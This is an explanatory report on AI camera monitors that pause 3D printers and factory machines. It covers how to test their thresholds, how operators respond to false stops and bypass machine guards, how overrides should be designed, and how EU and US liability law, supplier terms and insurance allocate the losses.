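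The test set should include borderline faults, since an obvious one will probably still trigger an alarm after the monitor has lost much of its sensitivity. It also needs good parts, or a monitor that rejects everything would pass. Vision Systems Design's *Next-Gen Machine Vision* describes setting a threshold with good samples and planted defects, typically within a 45-minute installation. A line making ten parts a minute produces 450 parts in that time. If all 450 were good and none were rejected, that would put the false-reject rate below about 0.7%, but only for the lighting and batch of material used in the test.

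### Re-testing after a change

A new version of a model can be better on average but worse for a particular workshop. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on text questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. After an update, the old threshold may therefore produce more false stops or more missed faults, even if the model makes fewer errors.

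PIC/S would have firms assess every change to the model, the system, the process or the objects in front of the camera, and justify any decision not to re-test. Not every change needs the full programme:

| Change | Reasonable minimum re-test |
|---|---|
| Camera moved or lamp replaced | Planted faults and several known good jobs |
| New material or product | Shadow mode and a new calibration check for that material or product |
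| New model version or prompt | Replay of the full test set, new calibration and threshold, then shadow mode |
| New machine software or stop command | Live pause and resumption on a cheap job |

The old version of the monitor can keep control while the new one runs beside it. If the two agree on 980 of 1,000 jobs, inspecting the other 20 will show which version is better, but it won't reveal the errors both versions make. The firm should also log how often it uses each test set, because repeated tuning against the same pictures gradually turns them into training data.

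An online model can change without the firm doing anything, so the contract should fix the version or guarantee notice of updates. Models that may give different answers to the same picture should be run several times per test. The draft *Annex 22* would keep such models, including large language models, out of critical uses in medicine factories. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency began reconsidering that position after a consultation in 2025 and planned a workshop for the summer of 2026 on safeguards that might make such uses acceptable.

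## How operators respond to false stops

Tests like these measure only the monitor. In use, a person usually decides what happens after each stop, so the number of faults the monitor prevents depends partly on that person's habits. For example, if the owner resumes every print without looking, a monitor that catches 90% of failed prints saves none of them.

Operators who lose patience with false stops may resume without checking, lower the sensitivity or switch the monitor off. If the software has no off switch, they may look for a way around it. Operators may instead find a monitor so reliable that they stop watching the process themselves.

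### What printer owners report

Posts on owners' forums illustrate most of these responses. The posts don't show how common each response is, because they are anecdotes and people with a problem are more likely to post.

In *Missing Colors+ False Spaghetti Detection*, a thread on printer maker Snapmaker's forum, an owner describes waking to find a print paused for no visible reason. The owner planned to watch the app from work and resume the print whenever it paused. Sensitivity was already on low, so the owner then switched detection off partway through the print.

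The owner of a Bambu Lab P2S complained in *AI detection is a mess* that the printer reported a foreign object on a clean plate at least once every three prints. The printer had no setting to disable this check, so the owner had to start nearly every print twice. The owner had turned every other detector down to low. The spaghetti detector then took 30 minutes to react to a print that had come off the plate, and another detector missed a jam that nearly destroyed the printer. The low settings may have contributed to both failures, though the post doesn't establish that.

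Another owner in the same thread had a better experience, and said every alert on an H2D had been about a real problem. In *Ai camera sensitivity*, one H2D owner disabled an alert within days of getting the machine, and another turned detection off because it worked badly with shiny black filament. A third had seen no false alarms, and said the detector had caught a real tangle within three seconds. An owner who prints mostly in black may therefore have good reason to switch off a detector that works well for someone else.

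### Experiments on ignored alarms

Psychologists call the tendency to disregard alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984) with people who were expecting an electric shock. They received three warnings over three minutes and could act to protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most of those who acted did so immediately after the first warning. If operators also decide this quickly, they need to see the evidence for an alarm as soon as the alarm occurs. A threatened shock is more personal than a paused machine, so the comparison is loose.

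Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a task that demanded attention and coordination. Alarms sounded while they worked, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly in proportion to their reliability, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all alarms or to almost none.

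Probability matching is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. Matching also means that the monitor and the person together catch fewer faults. In the first workshop, where 54% of the example monitor's alarms are justified, an owner who responded to a random 54% of them would respond to only about 49% of failures. In the careful workshop, where 18% of alarms are justified, an owner who matched that rate would respond to only about one failure in six.

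Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much it helps to let people check whether an alarm is justified. Across four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers of product that might be bad, and the students chose whether to send each one for rework while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. Between 10% and 90% of alarms were justified, depending on the group. Students lost the same number of points for reworking a good container as for letting a bad one through.

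| Experiment | Participants | Could they check an alarm? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | When half or fewer of the alarms were justified, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90% of them |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Nobody in the groups with the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90% of them |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Three people ignored more than 80% of alarms |
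| 4 | 60 | Yes, with a third task to do | When 10% of alarms were justified, 3 of 12 people ignored more than 90% of them |

In the first experiment, when most alarms were false and nobody could check them, students who ignored every alarm made the fewest mistakes and had more time for the arithmetic. In the second experiment, students could check an alarm by opening a picture of the heat distribution in the container, and they kept checking most alarms even when nine in ten were false. Because they checked, students in that group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. The figure was 87% in the group where nine in ten alarms were true, because students there often accepted alarms without looking at the picture.

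These results give a company good reason to send a picture with every stop. In the experiment, however, anyone who looked at the picture could always see the right answer. A printer owner may receive the same dark, blurred frame that caused the false stop, and checking it would then be much less useful. Checking also took time away from the arithmetic in the experiment.

### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

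Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with missed faults. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range. One group worked without help and one had a perfect alarm. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 faults but raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The fourth had an alarm that raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

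Students who got many false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a fault, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose alarm missed most faults and 0.82 seconds for those without an alarm. They were also worse than students without an alarm at telling faults from normal readings. When the alarm was false, they wrongly agreed with it 35% of the time. Students whose alarm missed most faults learned to watch the gauge themselves, and when the alarm missed a fault, they wrongly agreed with it only 5% of the time.

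Even when no alarm was sounding, students whose system gave many false alarms but never missed a fault steered worse than those with a perfect system, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be more noticeable than misses and therefore reduce trust in the whole system.

This is evidence that false alarms can harm human performance more than misses do, but it doesn't show where a firm should set its threshold. Half the trials contained a fault, and the screen showed after each trial whether the student had been right, so students found out about every missed fault, which may not happen in a workshop. The experiment also left out the harm a missed fault can cause, which may be far greater than the harm from any loss of attention.

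### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in real work. The study used radar tracks from 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. About 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often. Controllers had often begun to respond before the alert went off.

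That last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory results. Controllers watch the traffic themselves, so they can judge an alert at once against what they already know. The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had only the alarm to go on. Once they could check, most of them stopped ignoring alarms too.

Controllers also have more at stake than the students, because ignoring a true alert risks a collision rather than a loss of points. A false alert may also involve two aircraft that really are getting closer, which makes it more believable than a report of a foreign object on an empty plate. About half of the controllers' alerts were true, whereas some of the laboratory alarms were much less reliable. However, the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had trouble with an alarm that was right 56% of the time.

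The field study compared centres and did not change the false-alert rate at any one of them, so differences in staffing or traffic could have hidden a modest effect. It also doesn't cover alarms that are almost always false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace to be false. Controllers who respond well when half the alerts are true might not do so when almost none are.

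A technician standing beside a metal printer is more like the controllers, because they can look at the powder and may have seen the problem coming. Someone who gets a phone message during a meeting is more like a student with too many tasks. The same false-stop rate may therefore be harmless on the day shift but lead to careless resumptions at night, if operators then handle stops by phone.

### Defeated machine guards

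Factories have decades of experience with workers who disable equipment that stops a machine. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, surveyed safety experts in German metalworking firms. From 940 questionnaires, they estimated that people had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and another 23% temporarily. Inspectors examined 202 cases in detail. Workers often defeated a guard because it blocked their view of the process, and some machines could not do certain jobs with the guard working. Operators rated the resulting danger much lower than the inspectors did.

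*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a later survey by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. This doesn't show that the problem has shrunk since 2006, because the earlier survey covered protective devices in metalworking firms and the later one covered machines in many industries. The later estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6%. Both surveys rely on experts' estimates, and DGUV recruited its respondents partly through trade fairs and social media.

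In DGUV's survey, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults as an occasion for defeating a safeguard, more than named any other. Workers doing this need to see the machine move, which the guard prevents. About 45% said people often or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) similarly attributes most tampering to poor guard design that workers experience as harassment.

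Just over half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. In firms that tolerated this, the estimated share of affected machines was 33%, compared with 22.9% in other firms. The share reporting an accident appears to have been about twice as high, at 36.8% compared with 17.9%. Firms that tolerate tampering may also be careless in other ways, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

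These percentages can't be applied to print monitors, because guards protect people and print monitors usually protect only the product. The motives are probably similar, though. If a monitor keeps pausing a machine while a technician adjusts it, the technician has a reason to cover the lens. A set-up mode that logs alarms without stopping the machine would remove that reason.

### When nobody watches

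A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can lead operators to check less themselves. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a trial at a kitchen-appliance factory, where a robot arm with a camera scanned product panels. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the part 82% less often during inspection. The paper treats this as a reduction in visual workload, but it also gave operators fewer chances to notice defects the AI missed. Several operators said they felt less engaged, and some were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI. The trial's results do not show how often operators overrode the system or whether more defects got through.

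Manzey and colleagues' experiments suggest that workload makes this problem worse. In one group, about 7% of the containers that triggered no alarm were bad. Students with two tasks checked around 40% of the containers without alarms, but those with three tasks checked only about 9%. A firm that gives operators more machines because it has installed monitors should therefore expect the operators to check less, and should set aside time to inspect a sample of jobs that triggered no alarm.

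### Designing the override

Along with the picture, the operator should see which check raised the alarm, where in the frame it found the suspected fault, and how the same spot looked a few minutes earlier. One P2S owner reported getting repeated blob alerts without ever seeing anything that looked like a blob. A box around the suspect area might have shown the owner a scrap of plastic to remove, or at least given them something specific to report to the manufacturer.

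The monitor's explanation of a stop should be short. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models, not people, as reviewers of other systems' work. Giving them a detailed account of the reasoning reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and flawed items, this trade is worthwhile only if a miss does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it referred to reduced false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. People may react differently, but a marked picture is still quicker to check than a page of reasoning.

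The software should also require the operator to look at the picture before resuming the job. Showing the resume button only after the picture opens helps, but a hurried operator can still click through. Asking the operator to choose an answer, such as "tangled", "detached" or "nothing wrong", would be better because it requires some attention and gives the firm a record. At ten seconds each, checking the example monitor's 83 stops in 1,000 prints would take about 14 minutes in total. For a fault that a camera can't show clearly, such as a clog, someone may have to go to the machine.

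An override should normally expire when the job ends. Bambu Lab's support team told the P2S owner to disable the foreign-object check, as a temporary measure until an update arrived, by deleting a line from the printer's start-up instructions and saving the change. But an owner who forgets to restore the line could leave the check off long after the update has fixed the problem. A switch that skips the check for one print would avoid this.

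The log should record who resumed the job, what picture they saw, how long they looked and how the job turned out. It may later help determine whether a worker was at fault, but if managers use it mainly to blame people, workers will have a reason to unplug the camera instead of using the official override.

### Reading the override rate

The share of stops that operators override depends on how common real faults are and how carefully operators check. If they check carefully, it roughly measures the share of stops that are false. In the circuit-board inspection described earlier, a careful operator would reject about 99% of the flags. Pfab and Rothering point out that such false calls take up valuable staff time.

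The table shows how the override rate would vary for the example monitor, assuming that operators who look resume 95% of good prints and mistakenly resume 5% of failing ones.

| Situation, per 1,000 prints | Overrides | Share of stops overridden | Resumed prints that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prints fail, operators look | 38 | 46% | 2 |
| Only 10 prints fail, operators look | 38 | 78% | 0 or 1 |
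| 50 prints fail, false-stop rate doubles to 8% | 74 | 62% | 2 |
| 50 prints fail, operators resume everything | 83 | 100% | 45 |

The share of stops that operators override rises sharply when the workshop has fewer failures, even though the monitor is no worse. Overrides per 1,000 prints stay the same, so a firm should track both figures. A rise in overrides per 1,000 prints suggests that either the monitor is making more mistakes or operators have stopped checking prints before resuming them. The last column shows which, because careless operators resume many prints that then fail.

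When the override rate rises, a firm should inspect the camera, the lighting and recent alarms before it reprimands the operators. *Beyond Accuracy* recommends tracking false alarms on work known to be good, which gives a cleaner measurement than the override rate because it doesn't depend on an operator's judgement. A firm can do this with a few known good jobs each month.

### Whether easy overrides defeat the purpose

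Letting people restart a process with a tap may seem pointless if the monitor is supposed to stop processes they would otherwise let run. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where an explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, shows why this objection deserves attention. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the crew had set the general alarm not to sound automatically because managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at night. Sensors still reported to a control panel, but someone had to sound the alarm by hand. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. It is uncertain how many lives an automatic alarm would have saved.

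By Williams's account, this was a standing override, not one person's judgment that a particular alarm was false, and it affected everyone on board, including people who were asleep and could not check the panel. DGUV says that permanently defeated guards similarly endanger people who don't know the guards no longer work. A quarter of its respondents reported at least one accident caused by a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a notice from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to such tampering.

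Letting operators quickly override a stop for one job, after they have looked at the machine, gives them less reason to disable the monitor for good. Making every override difficult would not solve this problem. The P2S owner who couldn't switch off the foreign-object check started each print again, and the German inspectors found workers defeating guards because the machine offered no other way to do the job.

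The value of an override depends on how often operators wrongly resume a faulty job. Suppose that in the first workshop a cancelled good print wastes $30 and letting a failed one continue costs an extra $120. Compared with a monitor that always cancels, an override that rescues 95% of the 38 falsely stopped prints saves about $1,080 per 1,000 prints. The override is worth having if operators wrongly resume fewer than about 20% of the 45 failing prints, assuming the pause itself does no damage.

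If the missed fault would instead wreck a $12,000 machine, the limit falls to about 0.2%, and few operators are that careful. Overriding such a stop should require an in-person inspection of the machine and perhaps a second person's approval. Comparing costs is the wrong basis for overriding a stop that protects people from injury. The machine should stay in its safe state until someone has confirmed that the danger has passed, and any work that requires an open guard should have its own safe operating mode.

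## Who answers for a false stop in law and contract

Who bears the loss from a false stop depends largely on the kind of loss. A person injured by a defective product can often claim from its manufacturer even without a contract, but a business that has only lost money usually has to rely on its contracts. False stops mostly cause spoiled work, idle machines and late deliveries, so disputes over them tend to depend on terms the buyer had already accepted.

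### What product liability law covers

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It extends the definition of a product to software and digital manufacturing files, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The directive's text, as published by the Council of the EU, applies no-fault liability to software, including software built into other products. A detector inside a printer therefore counts as a product, or as part of one. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

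Even so, the directive rarely helps a factory that has suffered a false stop. Only natural persons can claim, so the factory itself cannot. The directive covers death or injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not lost production. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* gives the wording of the original proposal, which excluded property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a factory's batch, and the final directive keeps that exclusion.

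A hobbyist with a spoiled print comes closer to a valid claim, because the print is private property. But a product is defective under the directive only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a detector that pauses good prints is usually a nuisance rather than a danger. A laboratory worker would have a much stronger claim if a false stop switched off the coolant and the vessel burst.

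The directive can also affect an integrator that puts its own name on another company's detector. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade press article, explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about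 reviving such rules. One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The new Product Liability Directive already covers that kind of harm, but a factory's lost production would need a different rule.

American courts reach a similar result through the economic loss rule. In most states, this rule bars a commercial buyer from suing in tort (the law of wrongs outside contract) when a defective product has damaged only itself or caused only financial loss. The US Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986). Companies that had chartered oil tankers sued over defective turbines that had damaged only themselves. The Court limited the companies to claims under their contracts, reasoning that businesses can bargain over such risks in advance.

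If a false stop spoils a batch, the factory may be able to sue in tort, because the batch is not part of the monitor and courts often allow tort claims for damage to other property. Michigan's Supreme Court took a stricter view in Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives (1992), in which dairy farmers claimed that defective milking equipment had harmed their cows. The court limited the farmers to claims under sales law because they had bought the equipment for their business. Other states may be more permissive, but a factory would be unwise to rely on a tort claim when it could cover the loss in its contract.

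### What suppliers' terms exclude

Standard terms usually leave the customer with nearly all the cost of a false stop. The table compares the terms of two print-monitoring services with those of an industrial automation supplier.

| Supplier | Losses it excludes | Limit on what it pays | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplyPrint | Printer damage, wasted material, lost production time, missed deadlines | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Monitor use closely |
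| OctoEverywhere | Lost profits, work delays, inaccurate output | One month's fee, or $100 for free services | Protect its own equipment and data |
| Beckhoff | Ordinary negligence, unless it breaches an essential duty | For such a breach, foreseeable and typical damage | Validate, test and monitor the model |

SimplyPrint's *Service Level Agreement* (2026) applies its exclusions and cap to every customer, including those on the most expensive plan. Customers on that plan also get a 99.9% uptime guarantee, but it covers only whether the web dashboard and programming interface respond, so the detector could stop any number of good prints without breaching it.

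SimplyPrint's *Terms of Service* promise no particular accuracy and disclaim responsibility for failed prints and for damage from AI failure detection. They also state that "usage should be closely monitored". Many owners buy a detector so they don't have to watch the printer, but an owner who slept through a false stop would have trouble arguing that SimplyPrint had promised to replace supervision. Since November 2026, the terms have made clear that they do not limit the company's liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An ordinary false alarm is neither, though knowingly releasing a model that stopped most good prints might be. Unresolved disputes go to arbitration in Denmark, which would cost far more than most prints are worth.

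Under OctoEverywhere's *Terms and Conditions*, a paying customer can recover at most one month's fee, while someone using a free service can recover up to $100. A customer who pays less than $100 a month therefore has a lower limit than a free user.

Printer makers use similarly broad exclusions. Snapmaker's *Terms of Service* exclude lost profits, business interruption, property damage and personal injury, as far as the law allows. EU law doesn't allow much of this, because a manufacturer can't contract out of the Product Liability Directive. The exclusion is more likely to hold for a business's lost production. Formlabs' *Hardware Service Terms* exclude both direct and indirect damages, also as far as the law allows.

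Beckhoff's *License Agreement and Terms of Use* covers a web service that factories use to train AI models on their own data, such as images. The terms state that the resulting model can calculate only probabilities, disclaim its accuracy and its fitness for any purpose, and require the customer to test it before use. Leaving the testing to the customer is partly reasonable, since the factory chooses the training images and Beckhoff does not review them.

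Beckhoff accepts more liability than the print services do. Its liability is unlimited for intent, gross negligence and culpable injury, and it is also liable for ordinary negligence if it breaches a duty essential to the contract. German courts often strike out standard terms that exclude more than this, even between businesses. A factory that lost a batch would still have to show that Beckhoff breached an essential duty. A wrong score alone would hardly be enough, because Beckhoff warns in the contract that scores are only probabilities.

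Contract terms also cover who controls changes. Beckhoff may supply a newer version of its training service if the change is reasonable for the customer. Unlike an update to a detector that runs online, a new version of the training service need not alter a model that the factory has already downloaded. If a customer fails to give the necessary cooperation, ZEISS, which makes industrial measuring equipment, is not responsible for the consequences under its AI training terms.

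A buyer should read the contract's liability exclusions before comparing detection rates. If a vendor excludes liability for wasted material and lost production, its promise of high precision gives the buyer little financial protection unless the contract makes that promise a warranty with a remedy.

### Extra duties for monitors that protect people

A contract that makes the factory bear the loss of a spoiled batch still can't waive the safety rules for machinery. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers sources of injury or damage to health, so it doesn't apply to a false stop that only ruins a product. If the stop or the restart could hurt someone, the manufacturer must address that risk in the design.

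The regulation puts safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" in its strictest category, which requires an independent body to take part in the assessment. It is less clear whether that category includes a model that a vendor trains once and then freezes. Either way, the regulation lists software that performs a safety function as a safety component.

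Under the requirements that apply to stops, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. A person must normally restart it deliberately, but a machine in automatic mode may restart itself if this creates no danger. Operators must not be able to change settings in ways that could create a hazard, so a system that keeps people away from a robot could not have a sensitivity slider like the one on a print monitor unless every position was safe.

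The AI Act would originally have applied its own detailed rules to high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, the European Union moved most of those duties into machinery law. In principle, a manufacturer will not need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendment, stresses that the protection continues under another law. The European Commission must write the AI Act's relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

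| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| After 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products newly placed on the market or put into service |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, and equivalent rules within the Machinery Regulation |

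For about a year and a half, a machine with an AI safety component will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on machine learning, but not yet the AI Act's extra requirements.

One of those requirements is human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act provides that people supervising a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. If disregarding output includes overriding a false stop, this is in tension with the Machinery Regulation, which requires protective devices to be hard to bypass. A manufacturer can satisfy both by letting a trained person restart the machine after checking the danger zone, without giving anyone a button to ignore the next alarm.

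These duties do not apply to most quality monitors, but a vendor's description of its product can change that. Under the amended AI Act, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A vendor that advertises its camera as fire protection would struggle to argue that the camera only checks print quality. If the camera then fails to meet mandatory safety rules, an injured person can also more easily prove that it was defective.

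### Whether insurance fills the gap

Ordinary business insurance may not cover a false stop. Business-interruption policies typically pay for lost production only when physical damage to insured property caused the interruption, and a paused machine may be undamaged. The insurer and the factory might still argue about whether a batch that cooled and warped during the stop counts as damaged property.

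The suppliers' insurance has a similar gap. A general liability policy covers injury and damage to other people's property, but usually not a customer's lost output. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, can pay for financial loss caused by faulty work. But it would help only if the supplier was liable, and standard terms are written to prevent that.

Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These might apply to a vision-language model that writes out its verdict, but they don't seem to apply to a network that only turns a picture into a score. A factory that upgraded from such a network to a vision-language model could therefore lose cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader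 exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

Other insurers sell cover for this risk. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies for AI that performs worse than promised. Such a policy needs an agreed measure of performance, so a factory that has never counted its false stops would have little to base one on. Because policies differ, a firm should ask its insurer in writing whether it would pay for a batch lost to an AI monitor's mistake when no machine was damaged.

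### One lost batch under two sets of terms

Suppose a factory prints titanium brackets for an aircraft maker that rejects interrupted builds. Late in one build, the monitor pauses the printer although nothing is wrong. The factory has already spent $30,000 on powder, machine time and labour, and would have made a $10,000 profit by selling the batch for $40,000.

Three things led to the stop. The vendor had updated its model the week before. The integrator had left the threshold at the vendor's default of 70%, although the factory's specification called for 80%. The specification used the higher threshold because a false stop late in a build would waste four times what a justified stop would save. The factory was supposed to re-test the monitor after each update but had skipped this test.

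When replayed, the last pictures before the stop score 55% with the old model and 75% with the new one. The old model would have let the build continue at either threshold, and the new one would have let it continue at the 80% threshold. A re-test on recorded good builds would have shown the higher scores. The loss would not have happened without all three events, so each party can blame the other two.

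Under standard terms, the argument hardly affects who pays. The vendor and the integrator, like SimplyPrint, both exclude liability for wasted material and lost production, so the factory bears the whole $40,000. If a court struck out the vendor's exclusion but upheld a cap of 12 months' fees, the vendor would owe at most $3,000, its annual charge.

Now suppose the three had negotiated their terms. Under their contract, the vendor must announce updates 14 days ahead, the integrator must use the threshold in the specification, and the factory must re-test after each announcement. Any party that breaches its duty shares the $30,000 of wasted costs equally with any others in breach, and the factory always bears its own lost profit.

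| Terms and facts | Vendor pays | Integrator pays | Factory bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Negotiated terms; update announced, wrong threshold, re-test skipped | $0 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Negotiated terms; update not announced, wrong threshold | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Negotiated terms; update announced, factory had approved 70%, re-test skipped | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |

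The factory had a duty to re-test only if the vendor sent an email announcement, so that email changes the result by $15,000. The written approval of the threshold is worth the same amount to the integrator. A court might weigh the mistakes differently, but an equal split, though crude, spares the parties an expensive argument about percentages.

The vendor will want to be paid for accepting this risk. If it had to pay $15,000 once in every 100 years of service to a customer, the expected cost would be $150 per customer per year, or 5% of the fee. A bad update is the greater danger, because it could stop good builds at many factories in the same week. With 200 such claims, the vendor would owe $3 million. That is why small vendors insist on liability caps, and why a vendor that accepts liability should release updates to a few customers at a time.

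The operator on shift would not normally pay under either set of terms, since employers generally answer for their employees' ordinary mistakes.

### The records that decide a claim

None of the negotiated duties helps a party that can't prove what happened. These records would settle most of the questions in the example:

| Record | What it can establish | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
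| Model versions, update times and announcements | Whether the model had changed and the factory knew | Vendor |
| Specified threshold, actual threshold and approvals | Whether the integrator followed its instructions | Integrator and factory |
| Pictures and scores from before the stop | Whether another version or threshold would have let the build run | Vendor or factory |
| Re-test results | Whether a test would have revealed the problem | Factory |
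| Inspection of the stopped parts | Whether the stop was really false | Factory |
| Job costs and the customer's rejection | How much the factory lost and whether it could have saved the parts | Factory |

The factory should keep its own copies of all of them. Beckhoff accepts no obligation to store the pictures a customer uploads or the models it creates, and warns that nobody can exactly reproduce a model. The factory therefore needs the model file that was in use on the day of the stop as well as the training pictures, because training again on those pictures may give different scores.

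An online vendor might not hand over its old model, so the contract should require it to keep each version for a fixed period and rerun it on disputed pictures on request. SimplyPrint logs each alert, pause and cancellation in the print job's history and lets users rate detections as good or bad. The log shows when the monitor acted, but the factory would also need the score, the threshold and the model version to establish why. The same file should include the override record if an operator resumed the job.

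The law requires some logs for safety systems, but a factory can't count on using them in a dispute. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must enable a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, data on safety decisions must remain available for one year. Both logs are only for showing compliance to a national authority that gives reasons for its request. A buyer that wants access for a damages claim should include that right in the contract.

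The hardest fact to prove may be that the stop was false. The factory benefits if the parts are found sound and the vendor benefits if they are found defective, so an inspector chosen by both sides should examine the parts before anyone scraps them. A clean X-ray scan would support the factory's case, but it couldn't rule out a fault that would have developed in the remaining layers.

### How liability would change the threshold

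A vendor that pays for only one kind of error has a reason to cause more of the other. The earlier break-even rule shows how strong this effect could be. If the vendor pays a share *a* of the cost *F* of each false stop and a share *b* of the extra loss *M* from each missed fault, the threshold that minimises its payments is:

vendor's cheapest threshold = *a* × *F* / (*a* × *F* + *b* × *M*)

With a false stop costing $30 and a missed fault $120, the best threshold for the owner is 20%.

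| What the vendor pays for | Vendor's cheapest threshold |
|---|---|
| The same share of both errors | 20% |
| All of a false stop, a quarter of a missed fault | 50% |
| False stops only | 100%, so the monitor never stops anything |
| Missed faults only | 0%, so it stops at any suspicion |

No vendor would go to the last two extremes, because customers would leave, but liability for only one kind of error would still push vendors toward them. A vendor liable only for false stops might replace the automatic pause with a message, which moves the decision and the blame to the owner. If the vendor were liable only for missed faults, it would probably set a low threshold for stopping, and owners who tired of the false stops would switch the monitor off.

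If the vendor pays the same small share of both costs, it will prefer the same threshold as the owner. At 10%, the vendor would pay $3 for a false stop and $12 for a missed fault. For the monitor that makes 38 false stops and misses five faults in 1,000 prints, the vendor would pay $174 of the owner's $1,740 in losses. The vendor would have some reason to improve the detector, and the owner would still have a strong reason to clean the lens and re-test after updates. If the vendor paid for everything, the owner would have much less reason to do either.

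A cap can upset this balance even when the contract treats both errors alike. Suppose a false stop costs $30, a missed fault would wreck a $12,000 machine, and the vendor pays in full up to $100 per incident. The right threshold is about 0.25%, but the vendor's cheapest threshold is 30 / (30 + 100), or 23%. The vendor still pays the full $30 for a false stop but only $100 for a missed fault, so the cap favours a monitor that stops too late. The limit should be high enough to cover the larger of the two losses, or the contract should reduce both by the same proportion.

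Product liability law creates the opposite bias, in favor of stopping. A manufacturer can have to pay for injuries and a burnt house if its monitor misses a fire, but it usually pays nothing in court for a false stop in a factory. That bias is mostly desirable for functions that protect people, though needless shutdowns and people disabling the system are also dangerous. Carmakers face more pressure to avoid false stops, because cars that brake without cause have led to recalls and lawsuits.

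Standard terms for print monitors exclude both kinds of loss, so reputation and marketing probably influence vendors more than liability does. Vendors advertise the failures their monitors have caught, which gives them a reason to set a low threshold for stopping a print. Complaints about false stops give them a reason to raise it, and these complaints come quickly because owners notice every false stop.

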